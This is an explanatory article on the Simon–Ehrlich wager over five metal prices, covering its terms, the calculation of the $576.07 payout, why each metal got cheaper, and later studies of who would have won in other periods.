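# The Simon–Ehrlich wager on resource scarcity and its use in arguments about AI risk

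## What did Simon and Ehrlich bet on, and why?

In the autumn of 1980, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two of Ehrlich's colleagues $1,000 on whether the inflation-adjusted price of five metals would rise over the next ten years. Ehrlich expected it to rise because he thought a growing population was using up a finite planet. Simon expected it to fall because he thought people respond to shortages by finding ways around them. Simon won. People who doubt forecasts of disaster have cited the bet ever since, lately against those who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. Others have replied that the prices of five metals over ten years prove very little. Many retellings get the bet's terms slightly wrong, and some of those terms are important.

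### Ehrlich, Simon and the price of scarcity

Both men were 48 at the time. Ehrlich was a Stanford biology professor who specialised in butterflies, but he was famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne (the publisher insisted on a single name on the cover). The Ehrlichs argued that population had outgrown the food supply, and they opened the book with a forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s. In 1970 alone, Ehrlich gave 100 public lectures and appeared on 200 radio and television programmes, and over the years he was a guest on Johnny Carson's *The Tonight Show* at least 20 times. Critics have called him a neo-Malthusian, someone who expects population and consumption to outrun resources, as the English economist Thomas Malthus had expected population to outrun food.

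Ehrlich's view of prices followed from that. Pierre Desrochers, an admirer of Simon's, summarizes the reasoning in order to reject it in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager 25 years on* (Desrochers, 2015). If the store of valuable resources is absolutely finite and demand for it keeps growing, the price has to rise. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, similarly says Ehrlich expected population growth to deplete resources quickly and the cost of minerals to climb steeply as this happened.

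Simon came to the subject by an odder route. He had studied psychology at Harvard, served in the US Navy, taken an MBA and a doctorate in business economics at Chicago, and then run a mail-order and advertising agency in New York. His handbook on starting a mail-order business sold better than anything he wrote afterwards. From 1963 he taught at the University of Illinois, at first advertising and marketing. (He moved to the University of Maryland only in 1983, though HumanProgress, a website sympathetic to him, and Reason's *Julian Simon* both place him there at the time of the bet.)

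He also started out in favor of slowing population growth. In the 1960s Simon used his knowledge of marketing to promote birth control, and he calculated that poor countries would gain financially from each birth they averted. He changed his mind because of work published in 1967 by the economists Simon Kuznets and Richard Easterlin, who argued that the historical record did not show population growth harming economic growth. By 1975 he was arguing in academic journals that more people brought economic gains, and he later made the case in a book, *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human inventiveness. Writers often call him a cornucopian, after the horn of plenty, meaning someone who expects human invention to keep resources abundant.

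Simon accepted that resources run short. According to HumanProgress, he argued that a shortage pushes the price up, and people respond by consuming less, looking for new supplies, inventing or discovering substitutes, and recycling. His more controversial claim was that the price would end up lower than it had been before the shortage. The historian Paul Sabin explains in *Betting the Future of the Planet* (2013) that high prices attract investment, which produces new sources and cheaper methods. These remain after the shortage has passed, leading to abundance or even a glut. Sabin considers this the real insight behind Simon's victory. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026), a recollection by a friend of Ehrlich's, gives the example of billiard balls. As ivory grew expensive, inventors developed an early plastic to replace it, which eased the pressure on elephants.

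The theoretical dispute rested on a more basic disagreement about how to forecast. In *The Ultimate Resource*, Simon distinguished "engineering" forecasts from "economic" ones. An engineering forecast compares the known stock of a mineral with the rate of use to work out when it will run out. Simon thought this method repeatedly failed because the known stock includes only what people have so far found it worth looking for. He preferred to take the longest price record available and project its trend forward, unless there was a convincing reason to expect the coming period to differ. The weakness of his method is that it depends on the forecaster recognizing such a reason when one exists.

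Simon and Ehrlich agreed that population affects the price of resources but disagreed about the direction, so a bet on prices looked like a fair way to settle the dispute.

### The challenge

In 1980 Simon was an outsider. Christianity Today describes him as so far from conventional thinking that he struggled to get a hearing, and the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes his complaint that most of his best scientific work had "gone for naught". Then the journal *Science* printed his article attacking exaggerated forecasts of doom, including inflated figures from *Newsweek* and the United Nations for deaths in the West African drought of 1968 to 1973. Ehrlich was furious and publicly asked whether the editors could have found a reviewer who had to "take off his shoes to count to 20".

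The quarrel moved to another journal, *Social Science Quarterly*, where Simon made his offer. Ehrlich had remarked in 1969 or 1971 (accounts differ) that he "would take even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". Even money means that both sides stake the same amount, so Ehrlich was claiming a chance of at least one half. Simon thought this too silly to bother with, according to Ed Regis's profile in the magazine *Wired*, which Dunn (1997) quotes at length in the mailing-list post *ECON*. Simon instead offered a testable bet, staking $10,000 on his belief that the cost of raw materials not under government control, including grain and oil, "will not rise in the long run". Anyone who accepted could choose the material and any date more than a year away.

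Simon's reasons for betting were partly temperamental. He wrote in his autobiography that he had learned to say "Do you want to bet?" as a boy, because his father would make outrageous claims in an authoritative voice and refuse to hear questions. He seems to have felt something similar about Ehrlich, recalling that Ehrlich's huge audience left him "utterly helpless". Ehrlich's friends gave a less kind but compatible account. Legal Planet describes Simon as a skilled self-promoter with a background in advertising, who hounded Ehrlich and his colleagues in public and called them "false prophets".

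Ehrlich wrote that he and two colleagues, John Holdren of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Harte of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, accepted the offer "before other greedy people jump in". Regis thought Ehrlich saw a chance to show off the quality of his forecasts and prove Simon wrong. In their later book *Betrayal of Science and Reason*, the Ehrlichs explained that they regarded renewable resources as a better guide to the state of the planet than metals, but that the three scientists preferred a bet to hearing Simon say that environmental scientists would not back their claims with money. The three also thought they had a good chance of winning. All five of the metals they chose had risen in price between 1950 and 1975, and the steep inflation of the late 1970s made resources look even scarcer.

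### The terms

Ehrlich, Holdren and Harte picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, the metals they expected to rise most. The Smith School of Business' *Beyond the Bet* (2015) confirms that they also picked the period. Some people still complain that Simon restricted Ehrlich's side to metals. The exchange in which Dunn's post appeared began with a reader who had got that impression from a David Suzuki television documentary. But Simon's published offer named grain and oil, so Ehrlich's side was responsible if metals were a poor choice.

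According to HumanProgress, the two sides signed a contract on 6 October 1980 and agreed to compare metal prices on 29 September 1980 with those on 29 September 1990. The choice of dates can matter as much as the choice of metals. Sabin thinks Simon might have lost with a different starting year, because 1980 came at the end of a decade in which metal prices had mostly risen.

Ehrlich's side calculated how much of each metal $200 would buy at September 1980 prices, and those quantities made up the basket, though nobody actually bought the metal. Tin cost $8.72 a pound, for example, so its share was about 23 pounds. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again, and the loser would pay the winner the change in their real value. Real values and prices are corrected for general inflation, here using the US Consumer Price Index (CPI), the official measure of what American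 households pay for things. If a pound of metal costs 50 per cent more after a decade in which prices in general rose by 60 per cent, its real price has fallen by about 6 per cent, and Simon gains.

Ronald Bailey, writing in Reason, likens the bet to a futures contract in which Simon agreed to sell Ehrlich the basket in 1990 at its 1980 price. The comparison is apt because the payout depended on how much the basket's total price changed. A jump in tungsten could have made up for falls in copper and tin, and a tiny overall fall would have cost Ehrlich a few dollars. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, and only if all five metals became free, whereas Simon's possible loss had no limit. If the basket's real price had tripled, he would have owed $2,000.

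Simon first offered to bet $10,000, and Ehrlich's side agreed to the idea. Simon then cut the figure to $1,000. The reason he gave was that the bet was about the principle and not the amount, rather than that his risk was open-ended. Ehrlich and his partners complained about the cut, but it saved them more than $5,000 when they lost.

HumanProgress also mentions a clause that most retellings leave out, under which the agreement would be void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. That is five days before the payoff date in Regis's account, so one of the dates may be a mistake, or the contract may have set the test a few days early. The clause was presumably meant to keep military demand for metals, especially tungsten, from affecting the result. It apparently would not have covered a war that began and ended within the decade, and the parties could have disagreed about what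 counted as a war. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without declaring war, and HumanProgress thinks such conflicts should count. American troops were in Saudi Arabia in September 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, but the fighting did not start until January 1991, so the clause did not apply.

### The long run and the ten years

Simon had said that prices would not rise "in the long run", yet he bet on prices after ten years, and his published offer would have let Ehrlich choose a date only thirteen months away. By his own theory this was rash. He expected temporary price spikes, and his theory did not specify how long they would last, so he could have been right about the century and still lost in 1990. Equally, a fall over one decade is only weak support for a claim about the long run. Desrochers draws attention to the one-year minimum but does not seem troubled by it. Perhaps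 Simon thought the downward trend was strong enough to show over any period, or thought that nobody would take a fifty-year bet.

Ten years was a more natural length for Ehrlich. He had spent the 1970s saying that resources were close to depletion, and a shortage that close should raise prices within a decade.

There was a second gap, between what the two men measured and what they cared about. *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favours technological solutions, points out that neither side believed the bet was really about commodities, and that they were betting on scarcity against abundance. *Care to Wager Again?* (2021), by Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak, likewise describes a bet on future scarcity "as measured by changes in commodity prices". Metal prices were a proxy for whether humanity was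 running up against the limits of the planet. The two sides needed some proxy, because they could not write a contract on humanity's prospects, but they never quite agreed that metal prices were the right one. Simon's whole theory was about prices, but the Ehrlichs wrote afterwards that they had gone along with metals though they thought other things mattered more.

John Tierney, who reported the outcome for the *New York Times* in 1990, described the bet in grand terms, as one between "the Cassandra and the Dr. Pangloss of our era". Afflictor's *He Argues That Population Growth Constitutes Not A Crisis* reprints the opening passage, where the phrase appears. Pangloss is the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, and Cassandra is the prophet in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

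By September 1990 the world had over 800 million more people than in 1980, and the real prices of all five metals had fallen. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07, dated 11 October. He enclosed no note, according to *The Bet*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' review of Sabin's book. The two men later discussed a second bet but never agreed on one. Simon died on 8 February 1998, aged 65, and Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93.

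## How was the $576.07 worked out, and why did the metals get cheaper?

Ehrlich enclosed a sheet of metal prices with his cheque, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. With that sheet and the CPI, Simon could check the sum himself. For each metal, he would take the $200 stake and multiply it by the proportional change in the metal's real price over the decade. Then he would add the five results:

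Payoff = the sum, over the five metals, of $200 × (1990 real price ÷ 1980 price − 1)

Simon paid if the total was positive, and Ehrlich paid if it was negative. The real price here is the 1990 price divided by 1.587, the ratio of the 1990 consumer price index to the 1980 index. The index figures and most of the metal prices appear in *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013), a compilation by the US Geological Survey, the federal agency that keeps mineral statistics.

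Tin, for example, cost an average of $8.46 a pound in 1980 and $3.86 in 1990. Dividing $3.86 by 1.587 gives $2.43 in 1980 dollars, a fall of 71 per cent, so the $200 of tin added about $142 to what Ehrlich owed. The table gives the same calculation for all five metals. The copper prices come from Edelstein's *Copper*, an earlier USGS history of that metal.

| Metal | What $200 bought in 1980 | 1980 price | 1990 price | 1990 price in 1980 dollars | Real change | Effect on payoff |
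|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 197 lb | $1.01/lb | $1.23/lb | $0.78/lb | −23% | −$47 |
| Chromium | 57 lb | $3.48/lb | $2.98/lb | $1.88/lb | −46% | −$92 |
| Nickel | 68 lb | $2.96/lb | $4.02/lb | $2.53/lb | −14% | −$29 |
| Tin | 24 lb | $8.46/lb | $3.86/lb | $2.43/lb | −71% | −$142 |
| Tungsten | 1.54 units | $130/unit | $61/unit | $38/unit | −70% | −$141 |
| Whole basket | | $1,000 | $871 | $549 | −45% | −$451 |

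The table uses averages for whole years, whereas the bet used prices from one day in September, so the table can only approximate the settlement. The tungsten row probably understates the fall, because USGS lists the price of ore concentrate for 1980 but switches in 1989 to a processed compound that normally costs more. Concentrate alone was down to $31 a unit (20 pounds of tungsten trioxide) by late 1990, about 85 per cent below its 1980 price in real terms.

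The table uses the price of pure chromium metal. Most chromium goes into steel as an iron alloy called ferrochromium, whose price rose by about 5 per cent in cash terms over the decade, though it also fell after inflation. The bettors almost certainly used the pure metal's price too. According to Regis's account, quoted in *RE*, a post from the same mailing-list exchange as Dunn's, their chromium went from $3.90 a pound to $3.70, whereas ferrochromium in 1980 cost only about 44 cents per pound of chromium.

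### Two common slips

Regis also wrote that the price of each metal had fallen "without a single exception", and he illustrated this with cash prices, but it is true only after adjusting for inflation. In cash, chromium, tin and tungsten became cheaper, while copper rose by 22 per cent and nickel by 36 per cent. Ehrlich lost on copper and nickel because prices in general rose by 59 per cent. *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, states that copper, tin and tungsten fell by more than the other two rose. But copper rose in cash, and none of the five metals rose in real terms.

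The other slip is in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), which ends a list of the steps by saying that Ehrlich had to pay if the basket's price rose and Simon if it fell. This is backwards. The same list is correct for copper, where a 24 per cent fall means that Ehrlich owes $48.

### 36 per cent or 58 per cent?

A cheque for $576.07 on a $1,000 basket of metals looks like a fall of 58 per cent, and Our World in Data describes it that way. HumanProgress reports the same cheque but gives the real fall as 36 per cent, while Public Radio Tulsa reports an average fall of 50 per cent across the five metals. These figures should match, because with $200 on each metal, the average of the five percentage changes equals the percentage change in the basket.

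The most likely explanation is that Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. In that case, the $576.07 was worth $576.07 ÷ 1.587, or about $363, in 1980 dollars, which is 36 per cent of $1,000. HumanProgress does not show how it got its figure, but this calculation reproduces it. It also fits Bailey's comparison of the bet to a futures contract. The basket's 1980 price was equivalent to $1,587 in 1990 dollars, and if the metals were worth about $1,011 in 1990, Ehrlich owed the difference.

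The other reading, that the cheque was in 1980 dollars, is hard to reconcile with the prices. A 58 per cent fall in real terms would have left the basket worth about $673 in 1990 money. But copper and nickel had risen in cash terms, and at their average 1990 prices the bettors' holdings of those two would have fetched about $515. Chromium and tin, at the prices Regis gives, add another $279, which brings the total to more than $790 before counting tungsten. Copper and nickel could have sold for less that September than their 1990 average, but they would have had to be about 23 per cent cheaper to bring the basket down to $673, even if tungsten had become worthless.

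Our World in Data's own description, in which nickel and chromium became "only slightly cheaper", does not fit a 58 per cent fall either. Even if tin and tungsten had become free, they would have accounted for $400 of Ehrlich's payment, and copper accounted for another $48. Nickel and chromium would still have needed to fall by 32 per cent each to bring the total to $576.

The 1990-dollar reading does not match the table exactly. The basket fell by 45 per cent on yearly averages, which would have left Ehrlich owing about $716 in 1990 dollars, so it must have fallen less on September prices. Regis's September figures for chromium and tin close only a little of the gap. Copper, nickel and tungsten would have to account for the rest, and neither Regis nor HumanProgress gives their September prices. The sources do not quite settle the matter, but a fall of 36 per cent is much more likely to be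 right than one of 58 per cent.

### Had prices peaked in 1980?

Within months, people were arguing about why Simon had won. Meadows (1991), a newspaper column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, described the rival explanations. Some people credited technology, citing new ore deposits, better mining and refining, and substitute materials. Others credited timing. They said the bet was made when prices were at a peak, because the oil shock that followed the Iranian revolution had raised the price of everything that takes a lot of energy to produce. In their account, the world economy then stagnated and the oil price plunged, bringing metal prices down with it.

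Only two of the five metals were at or near a price peak in 1980. Adjusted for inflation with the USGS index, the price of tin was close to its 1970s high, and the price of chromium was the highest in any year for which the agency has one. In 1980 dollars, copper had fallen from $1.29 a pound in 1974 to $1.01 in 1980, and nickel from $3.26 in 1976 to $2.96. Tungsten had fallen by about a third from its 1977 peak by 1980.

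Ehrlich's side bought copper and nickel after a sharp two-year jump in their prices. Between 1978 and 1980 copper rose by 54 per cent in cash terms and nickel by 45 per cent, and strikes contributed to both rises. A strike at the Canadian nickel producer Inco ran from September 1978 to June 1979, and the company raised its price six times between February 1979 and the end of that year. A five-month strike hit American copper mines in 1980, the year of the bet. Prices pushed up by a strike tend to fall when the miners go back to work, however much ore is left in the ground.

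### What happened to each metal

Tin contributed most to Ehrlich's loss. Since 1956 the International Tin Council had managed its price under a series of agreements between producing and consuming countries, buying tin when the price was low and selling it when the price was high. The recession of 1981–82 cut consumption sharply, but the council kept buying with money borrowed from banks and metal traders until it reached its credit limit in late 1985. The London Metal Exchange, the main market for industrial metals, then stopped trading tin for about three years. The average price dropped from $5.96 a pound in 1985 to $3.83 in 1986 and was almost the same in 1990.

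The collapse of this cartel explains only part of tin's fall. In 1980 dollars, tin had already dropped from $8.46 to about $4.56 by 1985, while the council was still propping up the price, and the crash took it to $2.88 the next year. Nearly two-thirds of the decade's real fall came before the crash year. That earlier fall came from the recession and from general inflation, which reduced the real value of a price the council could barely hold steady in cash terms. The US government was also selling tin from its stockpile in the early 1980s. Piper and Nokleberg, in *Historical Trends in U.S. Mineral Statistics for Selected Non-Ferrous Metals*, find that tin's price peak in the 1980s had no relation to world production, which makes tin a poor gauge of scarcity in either direction.

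Tungsten cost Ehrlich almost as much, mainly because of China. Concentrate sold for a steady $120 to $140 a unit until late 1981, when the recession reached the market and China was exporting more each year. By late 1986 the price had fallen to $28. It recovered to $64 in 1988, then halved by the end of 1990, even though Western consumption was strong throughout. USGS attributes that last drop to continued oversupply from China. In 1991 the US government found that Chinese tungsten ore was selling in America below its fair value and imposed a duty of 151 per cent. The collapse of the Soviet Union, which the Adam Smith Institute also cites as a cause, came too late. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, more than a year after the settlement, and Russian tungsten began reaching the world market in 1992.

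Copper fell from 101 cents a pound in 1980 to 73 cents in 1982, which Edelstein blames on a recession that arrived just as world mine capacity was peaking. Oversupply then held prices down for five years and shut about a third of US mine production. People credit technology for cheaper copper more often than for any other metal, and the institute points to solvent extraction and electrowinning, which dissolves copper out of ore with acid and recovers it with an electric current. This let mines work copper oxide deposits that conventional smelting could not use. By the late 1990s the method produced about 30 per cent of newly mined copper refined in the United States, but it can't explain why the price fell when it did.

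Copper's later history supports Simon better. Low prices discouraged new mines, supplies tightened, and by 1989 copper cost 131 cents. Supply was still tight in 1990, as it had been in 1980, yet the real price was 23 per cent lower. Edelstein reports that heavy investment, particularly in the United States, had greatly raised output per worker, and producers could make a profit at prices that would once have closed them. Comparing two years of tight supply removes much of the effect of the business cycle, and the remaining fall in price looks more like the lasting gain Simon expected.

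Nickel followed a similar path over the decade, but its price swung more widely. After the oil shock and the recession, its real price fell in 1986 to the lowest level in the agency's series, which begins in 1910, and at least five producers closed operations during the slump. Demand for stainless steel then rose much faster than anyone in the trade had expected, and the average nickel price more than tripled to $6.25 a pound in 1988. It fell to $4.02 by 1990 as the Soviet Union shipped more nickel to the West, more scrap became available and production recovered. Based on yearly average prices, nickel cost Ehrlich only $29, the least of the five metals.

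Chromium's price is the hardest to explain. No exchange trades the metal, buyers and sellers keep their contracts confidential, and the published figures come from customs records and surveys by trade journals. USGS says its prices "fluctuate, often for no apparent reason". The price of the pure metal depends on demand for jet-engine alloys, processing costs and the supply of Chinese and Russian metal. After its 1980 high, the price fell by about 40 per cent in three years, then recovered most of the loss in cash terms but not after inflation.

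### Which causes were Simon's?

The copper industry's rising productivity fits Simon's claim that the responses to a shortage outlast it. Part of the copper glut also fits, since mining companies had expanded because of the high prices of the late 1970s.

Substitution is the mechanism writers mention most, but there is less evidence that it moved these five prices. Meadows lists fibre optics and satellites replacing copper wire, aluminium and plastic replacing tin in food packaging, fluorescent lights replacing tungsten bulbs, and ceramics replacing tungsten steel. These would all have reduced demand somewhat, but she gives no figures. Copper consumption and nickel demand were both growing at the end of the decade. Public Radio Tulsa gives the example of companies switching from aluminium to plastic packaging, but the bet did not include aluminium.

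Other causes had little to do with human inventiveness. A recession lowers metal prices whether the ore is plentiful or running out. Cheaper oil lowers the cost of mining and smelting, but the fall in oil prices also needs explaining. The tin council's bankruptcy ended government support for the tin price, and if a new cartel had formed in 1985 instead, Ehrlich would have gained for an equally irrelevant reason. China's tungsten exports depended largely on Chinese policy, and were so cheap that American officials treated them as unfair trade.

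Based on yearly average prices, tin and tungsten account for 63 per cent of Ehrlich's loss, while copper, the best example of new technology lowering a price, accounts for about 10 per cent. So most of the money Simon won came from the metals whose price falls had least to do with his theory. He would still have won without tin and tungsten, because the combined price of the other three metals fell by about 28 per cent in real terms.

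The Adam Smith Institute accepts that the immediate causes varied and argues that Simon was betting on exactly this kind of event. In its view, new techniques arrive, cartels break up and new producers enter the market often enough to bring prices down in the long run. This defence is reasonable, and it explains why Simon didn't need to know which metal would fall for which reason. It is stronger for tin, because a high managed price encouraged the substitution that helped to bankrupt the council. But the defence depends on such events pushing prices down more often than wars, strikes and new cartels push them up, and prices from the 1980s alone aren't enough to establish that.

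## Who would have won in other years?

The simplest way to check other years is to take the quantities of metal that Ehrlich's side chose in 1980 and price them in those years, using USGS prices and the CPI. The metals that cost $1,000 in 1980 would have cost about $209 in 1955, or $643 in 1980 dollars. In 2005 they would have cost $1,211, or $528 in 1980 dollars. Ehrlich would therefore have won a bet running from 1955 to 1980, when the basket's real price rose by about 55 per cent. Simon would have won from 1980 to 2005, when it fell by 47 per cent, and from 1955 to 2005, when it fell by 18 per cent.

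These figures are rough, because the chromium price is really from 1956 and the tungsten price from 1959. They also use the 1980 quantities, which at 1955 prices included nearly four times as much copper by value as tungsten, whereas someone making the same bet in 1955 would have put $200 into each metal. Putting equal money in each metal doesn't change the winners, but it raises Ehrlich's gain from 1955 to 1980 from 55 per cent to about 97 per cent and cuts Simon's over the half-century from 18 per cent to 11. Much of the difference comes from tungsten, whose price rose tenfold in cash terms, though the other four metals alone would have gained about 65 per cent.

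Recent price trends therefore favored Ehrlich's side when it chose the metals, but they stopped being a reliable guide just as the bet began. The blog post *betting planet revisited* (2011) quotes *The Economist*, which also blamed Ehrlich's timing but added that Simon "also had history on his side" because real commodity prices had fallen throughout the twentieth century. Several economists have since checked whether the historical record did favor Simon.

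### Every ten-year window since 1900

The first attempts looked at only a few windows, meaning the start and end dates of a bet. David McClintick and Ross Emmett, writing in 2005, found that Simon would have won by large margins in five of the ten decades of the twentieth century. He would also have won a single bet over the whole century. According to a summary of their article on the political website Daily Kos, the index of the five metals was about 50 per cent lower at the end of the period than in 1900. In 2008 the economist Mark Perry found that Simon would also have won a repeat of the bet from 1990 to 2000.

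Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tried every window available. They took USGS prices for 1900 to 2008 and corrected them with the CPI, using the historian John McCusker's estimates for the years before the index begins in 1913. For each starting year they imagined spending an equal sum on each of the five metals, as the bettors did, and then looked at the basket's real price ten years later. That gave 99 windows, and Ehrlich won 61.6 per cent of them, which is 61 wins to Simon's 38. His average return was 12.8 per cent. Over 25-year windows, of which there were 84, he won 59.5 per cent, with an average return of 15.0 per cent. The 1980s were among the 15 worst decades in the data for Ehrlich, so he picked a poor moment even by his own side's standards. (The paper repeats the slip that all five metals became cheaper in cash, but nothing in its calculations depends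 on this.)

Other writers often quote slightly different figures from an earlier draft, the 2009 working paper *Luck or Skill?*, whose data stop in 2007. In that draft, Simon wins 61.2 per cent of 98 ten-year windows, with a 10.5 per cent return, and 59.0 per cent of 83 windows of 25 years, with a 13.8 per cent return. The published version has one more year of prices, which adds one window of each length, and Ehrlich would have won both.

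That single year adds one window, 1998 to 2008, which lifts the average from 10.5 per cent over 99 windows to 12.8 per cent. If the rest of the data stayed the same, the added window must have returned about 240 per cent, nearly a fifth of Ehrlich's total net return over more than a century. Kiel and colleagues confirm that it was his best ten-year result in the whole series. Their claim that he would have won "by a wide margin" therefore depends a good deal on the few years in which metal prices shot up. The claim that he would have won more often than not is more robust, because removing one window barely changes the count.

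Hannah Ritchie's analysis for Our World in Data used the same agency's prices and the same deflator, but she scored each metal separately and compared only the start and end of calendar decades. The result was roughly an even split. She also found that if the original bet had ended in 1989 instead of 1990, nickel and chromium would have finished above their 1980 prices. Simon would very likely still have won on the basket as a whole, because tin and tungsten had fallen so far.

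Ehrlich wins about three-fifths of the baskets but only half of the individual metals, partly because the two studies used different windows, and decades that begin in a year ending in zero are a small sample of all decades. The design of the bet also matters. A price can fall by at most 100 per cent but can rise by much more, so in a basket bought with equal sums, large rises outweigh large falls. Suppose one metal doubles in real price and another halves. Scored separately, Simon and Ehrlich win one each. In a basket with $200 in each metal, the first is now worth $400 and the second $100, so the pair has gained 25 per cent and Ehrlich wins.

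An extreme case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each of the five metals independently either doubles or halves in price over the decade, with equal probability. Ehrlich wins if at least two double, because two metals at $400 and three at $100 come to $1,100, more than the original $1,000. That happens in 26 of the 32 possible outcomes, or 81 per cent of the time. Real metal prices usually move less than this and tend to rise and fall together in booms and recessions, both of which bring the figure closer to one half. Still, some of Ehrlich's lead in the study by Kiel and colleagues probably comes from how the bet was designed, and would remain even if metals had no tendency to become more expensive.

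Ritchie's chart of the full period shows prices moving up and down around a fairly steady level, with chromium perhaps a little higher in recent decades than in the early twentieth century. If the underlying trend is flat, a ten-year bet on one metal is close to a coin toss and a bet on the basket favours the buyer, so Ehrlich's 61 wins would not mean that the metals were running out. Ritchie thinks the long record favours Simon's view, since prices hardly changed while annual production of copper rose 40-fold and nickel 250-fold. A flat price also satisfies the wording of Simon's original offer, but not his stronger claim that a shortage leaves prices lower than before.

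### The bet as an investment

Seventeen years after his article with McClintick, Emmett revisited the wager with Jesse Grabowski, and the result looked better for Ehrlich. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski 2022) treats the wager as a financial trade. Ehrlich held a long position in five metals, which gains when prices rise, and Simon held the matching short position, which gains when they fall. The deal amounts to a forward contract, which is similar to the futures contract in Bailey's comparison. Standard methods for judging a portfolio can therefore be used to assess how well each man chose with what he knew in 1980.

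According to the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), neither man chose the terms of the bet especially well. Simon believed that raw materials in general would get cheaper, so he should have insisted on betting on as many of them as possible. With dozens of commodities, a strike or cartel in one market would have mattered less, but he let Ehrlich pick as few as he liked. Ehrlich was confident that prices in general would rise, yet his five metals were less sensitive to the general trend than others he could have picked.

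Fixing that mistake would not have saved Ehrlich. A portfolio chosen to follow the general trend as closely as possible would also have lost, and a more diversified one would have lost a few hundred dollars less. Emmett and Grabowski found a mix of commodities that carried the same risk as Ehrlich's and had a better expected return, given the information he had. The choice of metals thus affected the size of the payment more than it affected who won. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) also finds that Simon would have won the 1980s on all 42 commodities in an index compiled by the economist David Jacks, as well as on the five metals.

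To measure luck, Emmett and Grabowski simulated many possible price histories and settled the bet in each. Simon won 37 per cent of the time and Ehrlich 63 per cent. They also found that Ehrlich won slightly more often than Simon in the actual record for ten-year periods between 1903 and 2015. The simulated figure is very close to that of Kiel and colleagues, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears. A simulation of this sort has to take its typical rises, falls and swings from past prices, so it shows what would happen if prices kept behaving the same way and adds no new price data. It also keeps the structure of the bet, including the advantage that an equal-money basket gives the buyer.

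The paper's abstract states more cautiously that Ehrlich should win more often than not "with careful portfolio construction". On either wording, a sensible person in 1980 with no view about population might have thought Ehrlich's side of the bet slightly better.

### Paying in hours instead of dollars

In *Luck or insight?* (2020), Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy object to judging the wager by prices alone, arguing that a price means little until it is compared with income. They instead use time prices, the hours of work needed to buy something, calculated by dividing the money price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers, including benefits. Suppose a pound of metal costs $2 when a worker earns $10 an hour, and years later it costs $4 when the worker earns $40. The money price has doubled, but the time price has fallen from twelve minutes to six.

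The series from 1900 to 2019 contains 110 ten-year windows, and Simon would have won 54.2 per cent of them, with an average gain of 2.22 per cent. The count must contain a small error, since 59 wins out of 110 would be 53.6 per cent and 60 would be 54.5. Over the full period, the money price of the basket rose about 30-fold while blue-collar pay rose about 236-fold, so the time price, meaning the hours of work needed to buy the basket, fell by 87 per cent. The hours of work that bought one basket in 1900 bought 7.84 baskets in 2019. The time price was above its 1900 level in only five of the 119 years after 1900.

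A rough check of the published counts shows that the eleven extra years of data could not have changed the winner on their own. Simon won 38 of the 99 CPI windows that ended by 2008. Even if he had also won all eleven windows ending between 2009 and 2019, he would have had 49 out of 110, or 45 per cent. Assuming the two studies used the same metal prices, at least ten windows must have switched from Ehrlich to Simon because hourly pay replaced the CPI. The true number is likely to be higher, since the earliest of the extra windows began around 2000, when metals were cheap.

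In the HumanProgress article's figures, pay grew about 1.75 per cent a year faster than the price of the basket. If real metal prices were roughly flat over the century, as Ritchie's chart suggests, almost all of that gap is real wage growth. The gap compounds to 19 per cent over a decade, so if prices are measured against wages, metals could rise by nearly a fifth in real terms in a typical decade and Simon would still win. He did not have that advantage in 1980, because both sides agreed to use the CPI.

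Wages grow for many reasons unrelated to mining, such as factories installing electric motors and people staying in school longer. If a metal came from the same mine for a century, dug by the same methods, and its price followed the CPI exactly, its time price would still fall every year as real wages rose. Simon would win every bet on it, even though nobody had found more ore or a cheaper way to dig it. Likewise, if pay collapsed in a depression while the metal's price held steady, the metal would count as scarcer.

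Defenders of time prices have a good answer to part of this. Ehrlich predicted that copper would cost more, but he also expected people to become poorer as their numbers grew. If he had been right about that, an hour of work would have bought less and less. Simon believed that a larger population produces more ideas and therefore more income, so rising pay is part of his theory and not an outside influence on the test. The time price is the right measure of whether ordinary people can afford more metal than their great-grandparents could, and they clearly can.

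Measuring prices in hours of work answers a question about income. The CPI is better for judging whether a particular material has become harder to supply compared with everything else people buy, which is also closer to the question Ehrlich bet on in 1980. Results in hours of work also depend on whose pay is used. The hours that bought one basket in 1900 bought 7.84 in 2019 at blue-collar pay but 4.86 at unskilled labourers' pay, which lowers the yearly gain from 1.75 to 1.34 per cent. Both groups of workers are American, though the metals trade on a world market.

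### Leaving out the wars

Pooley and Tupy's second change moved the result further. Citing the war clause in the 1980 contract, they removed the years in which the United States was at war. They counted the two world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror, which covered 37 of the years from 1910 to 2019. Simon won 51 of the remaining 73 windows (69.9 per cent), with an average gain of 18.0 per cent.

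By back-calculation, Simon had won only eight or nine of the 37 windows they removed, and his average result in them was a loss of about 29 per cent. Leaving such windows out is defensible because a price rise caused by a war is weak evidence of how much ore remains, which is presumably why the bettors signed the clause.

The 69.9 per cent figure leaves out void bets, which neither man wins. If we keep all 110 windows and apply the clause as Pooley and Tupy read it, Simon wins 51, Ehrlich wins 22 and 37 are void. Simon still wins far more often than Ehrlich, but in fewer than half of the windows.

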